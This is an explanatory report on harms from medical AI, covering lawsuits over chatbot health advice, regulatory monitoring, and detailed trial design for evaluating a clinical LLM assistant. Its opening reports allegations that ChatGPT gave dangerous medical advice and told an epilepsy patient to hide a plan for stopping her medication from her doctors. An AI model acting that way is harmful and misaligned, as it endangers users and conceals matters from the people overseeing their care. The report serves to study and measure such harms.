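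Other lawsuits concern medical advice. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, had dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure. Tech Justice Law Project's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT advised him to stay "recliner-bound" and to treat his condition as serious only after eight to ten more episodes. About two weeks later, blood clots in his lungs nearly killed him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) covers a claim that a student died after ChatGPT recommended a combination of drugs. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026) reports that the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT gave her a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medicine and told her to hide the plan from her doctors.

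State governments have made similar claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI described its products as safe when they were harmful. To prove that, they may not need to show that the chatbot caused any particular death.

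OpenAI says ChatGPT was never designed to provide medical advice and "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care", as LegalReader quotes it. It also says that its safeguards detect distress and direct people to real-world help, and that it keeps improving them with clinicians.

In the best of these cases, both the injury and the chatbot's messages are well documented. Lawyers choose which messages to quote in a complaint, but a court can obtain the rest. The remaining dispute is over what would have happened if the chatbot had answered differently. Winters might have seen a doctor if the chatbot had told him to, and the doctor might or might not have found the clots. The alleged advice could have harmed him both by keeping him from a doctor and by keeping him still for weeks, which can promote clots. People don't sue when a chatbot sends them to hospital in time, so lawsuits can't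 show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

### How common such conversations are

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

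The figures come from OpenAI's own detection methods, and the company warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are rare. The figures also include people in distress regardless of the cause. Many were presumably ill before they used the chatbot, and some may have got help because of what it told them.

With so many users, many tragic cases will occur by coincidence. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million users resembled the general population and the chatbot had no effect on their risk, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year. If it raised the risk by 1%, there would be about 720 more deaths a year, and no one could distinguish these from the rest using case reports, however many were collected.

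### What it would take to test causation

A study would need a comparison group, because case reports include only people who came to harm. It would also need complete conversation logs from before the first symptoms. People who are becoming manic often sleep little and may spend the night typing, so heavy use just before a breakdown could be an early sign of the illness rather than a cause. The psychiatrists making the diagnoses would have to be unaware of how much each person had used a chatbot.

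A study could compare people admitted with a first episode of psychosis to similar people who stayed well, using chatbot logs from several months before the admissions. This is feasible with a few hundred patients, but people who are already vulnerable may be drawn to chatbots, and no adjustment could fully remove that bias.

Random assignment would remove it. Nobody could ethically assign people at risk to a chatbot suspected of reinforcing delusions, but a developer could take a change that it expects to make the product safer, such as a model that agrees with users less readily, and introduce it first to a randomly chosen half of users. Suppose 25 in 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode in a year and the old version raises this to 30. A trial would need about 1.7 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more people than took part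 in the four-week randomised studies of chatbot use, but a small fraction of ChatGPT's users. The hard part would be linking accounts to medical records, which would require users' consent and the cooperation of health services.

### Who has to watch and report

American reporting duties for AI devices are the ones behind MAUDE. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on August 18, 2026, asks how the agency should handle products whose answers vary and evolve. It changes no rules. The FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the ideas in it would need new legal powers. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions, on subjects that include assessing risk, monitoring after sale and AI agents. Comments closed on October 19, by which time patients, health care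 providers and companies had sent hundreds, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

The most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a product before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists this among the main points of the FDA's paper. A good argument for the trade is that testing before sale can't reveal how clinicians will respond to a product over months of use. But the trade depends on good monitoring, which a database could not provide if none of its reports on AI devices give the location.

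Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that health care provider groups are lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance, on the grounds that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. This is true of the model itself, but only the hospital can see whether its nurses read the alerts, so a developer would need the hospital's help with this monitoring.

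The FDA has also contracted ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, to develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract in November 2026. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part and that Schabacker gave no timetable. ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI, and some have begun to arrive. The network will make incidents easier to report, and the evaluation could supply the measurements over time that reports lack.

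Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to take a failing device out of use. He doubts that requiring a clinician to look at an AI-read X-ray gives much protection, because the hospital can't learn from a brief glance how often reviewers catch serious errors.

In the European Union, manufacturers must run a surveillance system for every medical device they sell. They must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if there is a serious threat to public health. If they correct a device for safety reasons when it is already in use, they must also issue a safety notice. Great Britain has had the same three deadlines since June 2025. The EU's AI Act will add monitoring duties for high-risk AI, but these do not yet apply to medical devices.

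Incident reporting depends on regulators having the staff to read the reports they receive. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, writes that Britain, the EU and the United States all shifted oversight of medical AI towards real-world use during 2026, and that patients will benefit only if somebody enforces and pays for the monitoring. According to Reuters, an FDA unit that assessed AI in medical imaging lost about 15 of its 40 scientists in early 2025.

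### Products outside the rules

These rules cover medical devices, and whether software counts as one depends largely on what its maker says it is for. A program sold to diagnose heart failure is a device, but a general-purpose chatbot usually isn't, even if millions of people ask it about their heart health. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT was never designed to give medical advice is therefore both a defence in court and a reason device regulators don't supervise it.

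Companion chatbots, most wellness apps and software that only writes up a doctor's notes fall outside the rules in the same way. American law also exempts some decision-support software, provided the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. This condition may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because physicians in the experiments with CORA's citations often accepted a wrong answer when a cited passage seemed to support it.

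The device rules do not require anyone to report injuries from products in these groups, or to look for them. If a certified diagnostic program had given Winters the same advice, its manufacturer would have had to consider whether to report the embolism to a regulator. Because the advice allegedly came from ChatGPT, the public learned of the case from a lawsuit a year later.

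## How to design a clinical evaluation of a deployed system

Suppose a network of 40 clinics has bought an LLM assistant and wants to know whether it harms patients. The assistant reads a clinician's notes during a visit, suggests diagnoses, comments on the treatment plan and drafts the patient's take-home instructions. It has done well in pre-deployment testing and a small pilot, so the network now has to design a trial.

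### Listing the ways the assistant could do harm

Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend working from "critical user journeys". A team writes down who uses the system, what they want to achieve and each step they take, including likely misuse. For the assistant, one such journey is an ordinary visit:

| Step | Possible harm | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician types a hurried note | The assistant reassures the clinician about a patient whose worst symptom is missing from the note | Comparing notes with patients' own accounts |
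| The assistant criticises the plan | The clinician drops a correct plan for a wrong one | Recording the plan before and after the advice |
| The assistant makes no comment | The clinician takes silence for approval and stops checking | Error rates in visits without comments, with and without the assistant |
| The clinician reads the comments | The next patient waits longer | Waiting times and outcomes for everyone at the clinic |
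| The patient reads the instructions at home | The patient misunderstands them and comes back too late | A phone call two weeks later |

The last two harms can happen even if everything the assistant writes is accurate, so a trial has to look for patient harms as well as AI errors. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Kale, Hogg and colleagues, 2024) defines the two separately, with an AI error being any inaccurate output and a patient harm being injury or damage to health.

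Some researchers plan for harms of this kind. *A WeChat-based, expert knowledge-constrained artificial intelligence health education intervention*, a trial protocol for surgical patients, lists misunderstood information, anxiety, unsuitable self-care and delayed consultations among the possible harms. The protocol *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* instead rates the risk as minimal because the software adds a safety measure "without altering usual care". But the software can prevent cardiac arrests only if it changes care. Wilson's team also assumed minimal risk when they tested the kidney alert.

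### Choosing the comparison

The network has to decide whether to keep the assistant, so the evaluation should mainly compare clinicians who have it with clinicians who work as usual.

Evaluators can also test the AI alone, without treating any patient on its advice. The software can run during the control group's visits without showing clinicians its output, and doctors can later grade what it would have recommended. If that advice is better than the plans of clinicians who could see the AI's output, those clinicians are failing to use good advice. If it is worse, they are catching mistakes, and the network would be unwise to let the assistant work with less supervision.

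The control group's "usual care" may already include AI. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) cites a survey of 1,000 British doctors, 20% of whom used generative AI in their practice. Control clinicians who use a chatbot get part of what the trial is testing. Banning chatbots would make the control group unlike real clinics, so it is better to allow them and ask clinicians how often they use them.

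### Choosing whom to randomise

The cheapest method is to randomise patients, so that the assistant is on for some of a clinician's visits and off for others. But a clinician who learns from the assistant will treat later control patients differently. This contamination makes the two groups more alike. To avoid it, Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians rather than patients in the Kenyan trial.

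A trial that randomises clinicians needs more patients than one that randomises patients individually. Patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. The within-clinician correlation measures this similarity. With 94 patients per clinician, as in Kenya, and an illustrative correlation of 0.01, the trial needs 1 + 93 × 0.01 = 1.93 times as many patients. The Kenyan planners assumed a factor of 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.006.

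The table shows the effective sample size that the Kenyan trial's 9,691 patients would provide under each method, assuming a correlation of 0.01 throughout. With about 606 patients at each of 16 clinics, the factor for randomising clinics is 7.05.

| Who is randomised | Risk of contamination | Cost | Equivalent number of independent patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | High, because each clinician treats both groups | Lowest | 9,691 |
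| Clinicians | Moderate, because colleagues talk and share patients | 1.93 times the patients | About 5,000 |
| Clinics | Low, unless staff move between clinics | 7.05 times the patients | About 1,400 |
| Clinics, in staggered order | Low between clinics, but other changes over time can distort the result | A longer trial, with data from every clinic throughout | Depends on the number of steps |

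Contamination also increases the number of patients a trial needs. If control patients get a fraction *c* of the assistant's benefit, the difference between the groups shrinks to 1 − *c* of its true size, and the trial needs about 1/(1 − *c*)² times as many patients. At 28% contamination, that factor is also 1.93. Randomising patients therefore requires a smaller trial only if clinicians carry over less than 28% of the benefit. Even then, the trial underestimates the assistant's effect, and adding patients can't correct this. Randomising clinics instead of clinicians would reduce the number of patients needed only if clinicians passed on nearly half of the benefit to their colleagues.

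In a staggered introduction, or stepped-wedge trial, every clinic starts without the assistant and gets it at a randomly assigned time. In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) explain that researchers can then compare each clinic with its own earlier results and with clinics that don't have the assistant yet. They cite a trial by Manz and colleagues in which predictions of death, combined with nudges to doctors, led to more conversations about patients' goals of care.

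A stepped-wedge trial, in which sites switch to the assistant one at a time in random order, suits a network that already intends to give everyone the assistant. But most of the visits with the assistant take place later than those without it, so a winter flu season can look like an effect of the software unless the analysis allows for it. Trials with few sites are also less reliable. Four hospitals can switch in only 24 possible orders, and an unlucky order could easily produce a misleading result. Once the last site has switched, there is no control group left for detecting harms that take longer to appear.

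An evaluation would need fewer people if each clinician worked for a month with the assistant and a month without it. But *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for studies of AI in heart imaging, warns that what clinicians learn in one period can carry over to the next.

Randomising clinicians seems the best compromise for this network. The network should randomise them separately within each clinic to avoid the uneven groups that made the Kenyan result hard to interpret.

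### Choosing outcomes and counting patients

The main outcome should matter to patients, happen often enough to measure, and be something the assistant could plausibly change. Few outcomes in primary care meet all three conditions. Agweyu and colleagues say it is still an open question which outcome suits a general-purpose tool in such a broad field.

Whichever outcome the network chooses, the people measuring it should not know who had the AI assistant. In Kenya, research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two doctors then judged each possible treatment failure independently, without seeing the AI's output, and a third settled any remaining disagreement.

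To calculate the size of the trial, let p₁ and p₂ be the event rates without and with the assistant. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), each group needs

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. The 7.84 combines the chosen power with the usual 5% significance threshold. To detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, the formula gives about 2,300 patients per group, or 4,600 in total. Multiplying by 1.93 for clustering gives 8,900. The Kenyan planners, who made slightly different assumptions, aimed for 9,000.

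Serious events are much rarer. In the Kenyan control group, 0.37% of patients died or were admitted to hospital. Applying the trial's adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 would lower this to 0.28%. Detecting that difference would take about 63,000 patients per group, or 125,000 in total, and accounting for clustering would raise the total to about 242,000. If the rate with the tool were 0.30%, as in the trial's raw counts, the total before clustering would be about 214,000. Agweyu and colleagues report simulations that also suggested more than 100,000 patients would be needed, and those responsible for the trial decided not to extend it.

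Running the trial for longer with the same clinicians would not solve this. With *k* clinicians and a correlation of 0.01, the trial can never be equivalent to more than *k*/0.01 independent patients, however many each clinician sees. The Kenyan trial's 103 officers could therefore have provided the equivalent of at most 10,300. A trial equivalent to 125,000 independent patients would need more than 1,250 clinicians, probably from several networks.

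Even if a trial records no harmful events, the true rate of harm could be well above zero. If the true rate of a harm is *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* patients is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. For the 4,693 Kenyan patients with the tool, that rate is about 1 in 1,560. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the network would need to see no harmful events in about 30,000 patients with the tool.

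The network should also measure how the assistant affects clinicians. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that evaluations of generative AI should include how well people perform without it after they have used it. Both groups of clinicians could work through a few written cases without the assistant before the trial and at its end, which might give an early sign of deskilling.

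### How much harm to tolerate

A trial may find no significant difference in harm because it was too small to detect one. In a non-inferiority trial, such as the MASAI breast-screening trial, researchers guard against this by setting a margin in advance, which is the largest worsening they will tolerate. They conclude that the system is non-inferior only if the whole confidence interval lies on the safe side of that margin.

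Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that they had not set a margin for their study in Kenya. The tool would have passed on deaths and hospital admissions only with a margin that allowed the odds to nearly double. For treatment failure, the upper end of the interval for the odds ratio was 1.08, so the tool would have passed with MASAI's 20% margin. But choosing a margin after seeing the results would prove little.

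A stricter margin requires more patients. Suppose 0.37% of patients have a serious event with or without the assistant. To rule out one extra event per 1,000 patients, the network would need about 116,000 patients, before accounting for clustering. With a margin of five extra events per 1,000, it would need only 4,600, but it could then declare the assistant acceptable even if serious events had more than doubled.

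A reasonable margin depends on how much patients benefit. If the assistant mainly saves clinicians time, any extra deaths are hard to justify. A tool that has already prevented many treatment failures could justify a slightly wider margin for a milder harm, such as extra blood tests.

A carelessly run non-inferiority trial can pass a harmful tool. If half the clinicians never open the assistant, or the control group gets access to it, the groups become more alike and harm is harder to detect. In a trial looking for benefit, the same faults make the tool less likely to pass. Evaluators therefore can't interpret a finding of "no worse" without knowing how much clinicians in each group used the assistant.

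### Recording what clinicians saw and did

For every visit, the software should record what the clinician typed, what the assistant displayed and when, whether the clinician opened it, and how the plan changed afterwards. For visits in the control group, it should generate and store the assistant's output without showing it. The network also needs pharmacy and laboratory records, because patients do not always receive the care in the plan.

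To calculate the reliance measures used in the laboratory experiments, the network has to know what the clinician would have done without the advice. Asking clinicians for a plan before every piece of advice would slow the clinic down and might make them think harder than usual. Asking in a random 5% of visits would be enough.

These records also help estimate harms too rare to count directly. Suppose doctors review a random sample of visits and find that the advice is wrong in 5% of them, that clinicians adopt 30% of the wrong advice, and that 2% of the patients affected come to serious harm. In 10,000 visits, there would be 500 pieces of wrong advice, 150 wrong decisions and three patients seriously harmed. No affordable trial could detect three such cases against the background of ordinary illness, but a few hundred reviewed cases can give a fair estimate of the first two percentages.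 The third depends partly on medical judgement, and the calculation leaves out harms such as distraction, which don't depend on wrong advice.

Unlike the Kenyan panel's safety check, the review should include visits in which the assistant made no comment.

### Safety limits and stopping rules

An independent safety board should see the results by group while the trial is running. In the Kenyan trial, the board held an early review after 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. *Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications*, the protocol for a trial after heart surgery, schedules board meetings for when a quarter, half and three-quarters of the patients have enrolled.

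Checking the results repeatedly increases the chance of a false result. With four checks at the usual 5% threshold, including the final analysis, a tool with no effect has about a 13% chance of appearing helpful or harmful at least once. Trials therefore usually require stronger evidence at the early checks. A board can reasonably accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, because wrongly pausing a useful assistant for two weeks usually harms patients less than leaving a dangerous one on.

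Early counts are also tiny. At the Kenyan rate, the first 1,000 patients would have about three serious events, and chance alone would put all three in the group with the assistant one time in eight. The board therefore has to read the individual cases, and a single case should be enough to trigger some of its rules. For example, if a patient receives a drug that the assistant recommended despite a recorded allergy, the network could switch off drug advice that day. The heart-surgery protocol defines an AI performance error in advance as either a serious complication with no high-risk alert in the preceding 48 hours or repeated alerts about a patient with no sign of trouble.

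Fosset and colleagues suggest pausing a tool only for the affected patients. In their example, a sepsis model becomes unreliable for people aged 70 and over, so the hospital turns off its alerts for them, corrects the model, runs it silently for seven days and then turns the alerts back on. This is sensible when the fault is obvious. Relying on outcomes alone is risky, because a team that checks ten separate groups at the 5% significance threshold has about a 40% chance of finding at least one false signal.

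The cardiac arrest protocol has a useful extra safeguard. Anyone at the four hospitals' existing regular meetings about deaths and cardiac arrests can report a possible harm, including disruption to the staff's work, directly to the safety board.

### Fixing or tracking the version

The network should freeze the software for the length of the trial if it can. In Kenya, the researchers used one release of GPT-4o with fixed settings. A model's name is not enough to identify what a trial tested. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system's behaviour also depends on its hidden instructions, its settings, and whether people reach it through a website or a programming interface. The paper cites a simulation that gave GPT-4o the same four emergency cases 250 times at each of five temperatures, a setting that controls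 how random the answers are. When the temperature rose from 0 to 1, the accuracy of the leading diagnosis fell from 100% to 89.4%, and the average number of different diagnoses rose from 4.5 to about 26.

Vendors sometimes update models without announcing it. The network can check for this by running the same 50 test cases every night and looking for changes in the answers.

If an update is unavoidable, perhaps because the old version has a dangerous fault, the network should record the exact time of the change and keep the control group running. It can then compare each version with control patients from the same weeks. Each comparison will have fewer patients, so if the update comes halfway through, both confidence intervals will be about 1.4 times as wide as for the whole trial.

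Fosset and colleagues suggest using a statistical model, the parametric g-formula, to estimate what would have happened if the old version had stayed in place. This estimate is only as reliable as the model's assumptions. If both versions are safe enough to use, randomising clinicians between them gives a more reliable estimate.

### Whether trials are too slow for AI

Fosset and colleagues argue that conventional randomised trials are poorly suited to evaluating AI. A trial usually takes at least a year, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Medical definitions can also change during a trial. In 2016 the international definition of sepsis shifted from signs of inflammation to organ damage, so researchers running a sepsis trial at the time would have had to change what they measured. Fosset and colleagues add that results from one hospital may not hold in another, and that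 the controlled conditions of a trial remove the practical problems that determine whether a tool works.

The most serious point Fosset's team make is about speed. Most of their examples for the other points are failures of accuracy testing. One is a model that predicted patients' response to schizophrenia treatment little better than chance at new sites. Another is the Thai eye-screening system, which had trouble with dim rooms and slow internet connections. A trial in ordinary clinics would have exposed both problems. Fosset's team don't want to abandon randomisation either, and recommend more flexible trials in routine care.

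Trials can also take much less than a year. The Kenyan researchers enrolled their patients in 12 weeks and followed each for 14 days. Their paper came out nearly 11 months after follow-up ended, when GPT-4o was already an old model. A network that writes its analysis code before the trial starts could have its own answer within weeks, but slow harms such as deskilling would take longer to measure.

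In an adaptive platform trial, researchers use one permanent protocol to add new versions of the system as they appear, drop those that do badly and assign more patients to those that seem to work. The network would have to design and approve the trial only once, but each added version divides the same patients into smaller groups. Researchers also need to compare patients on a new version with control patients from the same weeks, because earlier controls may have received different care.

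Rosenthal and colleagues propose letting the system keep learning during the trial. In their "dynamic deployment", researchers test the model, users, screen design and updates together as one treatment, and judge it by patient outcomes. They cite as a precedent early drug trials of the kind used in cancer research, in which a statistical model learns from each patient and adjusts how it assigns the next ones. This precedent is weaker than it seems, because only the assignment changes in those trials, while the drug stays the same.

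If the network tried this, it would learn whether a policy of constantly updating the assistant had worked on average, but a bad version that ran for two weeks could harm patients without showing up in the overall result. Rosenthal and colleagues accept that the risks may outweigh the benefits for surgical robots and fully autonomous systems. They also note that hospitals can't retrain many of the leading LLMs because the companies that own them don't allow it.

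### Estimating the effect of a new model from an old trial

*Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) offers a way to reuse a finished trial to evaluate a new model. For each type of patient, the method determines the new model's output, then finds trial patients of that type who were treated under a model that gave the same output. Those patients' outcomes indicate what the new model would achieve.

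They tested this on simulated patients in four equally common groups. Group A was the most likely to fall ill, but clinicians were already watching these patients, so an alert helped them little. Alerts helped patients in groups B, C and D much more. The simulated trial had a control arm, a model that alerted clinicians about group B, and a model that alerted them about groups C and D. Neither of two new models had been in the trial. The table works out the expected results from the paper's figures, leaving aside chance:

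| New model | Accuracy in predicting illness | True survival | Survival inferred from the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts for B, C and D | 47.5% | 71% | 70% to 83% |
| Alerts for A and B | 62.5% | 48% | 36% to 63% |

The more accurate model would save fewer people. In the trial, 57% of patients survived under the best model, so the data are enough to show that the model alerting for B, C and D would be better. The range for the other model is wide because nobody in the trial received an alert about group A.

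The method depends on three main assumptions. First, for the same patient and output, a more accurate model never leads to a worse outcome, since clinicians have better reason to trust it. Second, a "neutral" output, such as no alert, has the same effect as having no model. Third, outcomes have a known minimum and maximum, such as death and survival, which limits how bad or good the unknown cases can be.

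Automation bias threatens the first two. A clinician who trusts a very accurate model may stop checking it, so its rare mistakes could do more harm than the same mistakes from a model nobody trusts. The absence of an alert can also affect care if a nurse takes it to mean that the patient is stable.

Chen and Oberst show how trial data can expose such problems. To test the neutrality assumption, researchers compare patients in the model group who triggered no alert with similar patients in the control group. If the patients in the model group do worse, the assumption is false. The network should make this comparison even if it never updates the assistant, because the comparison directly measures the harm done when the system gives no alert. A small trial could easily miss a difference, so finding none doesn't prove that the absence of an alert is harmless.

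LLMs pose a further problem because two models almost never write the same text. The network would have to sort outputs into categories, such as "recommends an antibiotic", and assume that the wording makes no difference, although the experiments with persuasive explanations suggest that it does. The method therefore seems safest for small changes to a simple alert, such as raising its threshold. Lowering the threshold would produce alerts for patients who never had them in the trial, and the trial provides little evidence about the effects of those alerts.

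Chen and Oberst recommend including several models in the original trial, which lets researchers compare more future versions and test the assumptions better. However, this leaves fewer patients per model. A major new version of the assistant still needs a short new trial.

### What trial reports have to include

Two guidelines cover most of what the network should publish. One of them, DECIDE-AI, is for small early studies. Fosset and colleagues summarize its key requirements as documenting how the system fitted into the workflow, how clinicians interacted with it and how it changed between rounds.

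CONSORT-AI covers full randomised trials. It requires researchers to report which version of the system they used, how people handled the input and what expertise they needed, and how the output contributed to decisions. They must also report any analysis of the system's errors, including how they identified the errors, or justify not doing such an analysis. A team can therefore follow the guideline without looking for errors, as long as it gives a reason.

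Ko and colleagues checked 74 reports of randomised trials of generative AI in medicine against CONSORT-AI. They counted an item as fully reported only if a report covered every part of it.

| What the paper should report | Papers that fully did so |
|---|---|
| The system's errors and how researchers identified them | 36.5% |
| The version | 23.0% |
| How people handled the input, and the expertise they needed | 33.8% |
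| How the output contributed to decisions | 51.5% |
| How researchers dealt with poor or missing input | None |

All 23 trials with clinicians as users explained how the output contributed to decisions, compared with only six of the 38 with patients or the public. The Oxford trial found that members of the public often leave out important symptoms when they use a chatbot, so input is a particular problem with these users. Papers that cited CONSORT-AI were no better at reporting errors or versions than papers that didn't.

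Other reviews found similar gaps. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* found that two of 11 studies had planned in advance how to monitor adverse events, mainly through patients' reports. None of the 11 reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* found that both protocols and finished trials lacked information on how researchers would identify and analyse errors. In preliminary searches, Kale and colleagues found that trial reports often did not mention adverse events.

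Trials of drugs and other treatments have had the same fault. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the general guide to reporting trials, cites a review of 133 reports in leading medical journals from 2006 and 2007, and 27% of them gave no information on severe adverse events. But the failure to report harm is even less reassuring in the AI trials because they are small. The median trial in Ko's review had 100 participants. If 50 of them used the AI and none came to harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 6%.
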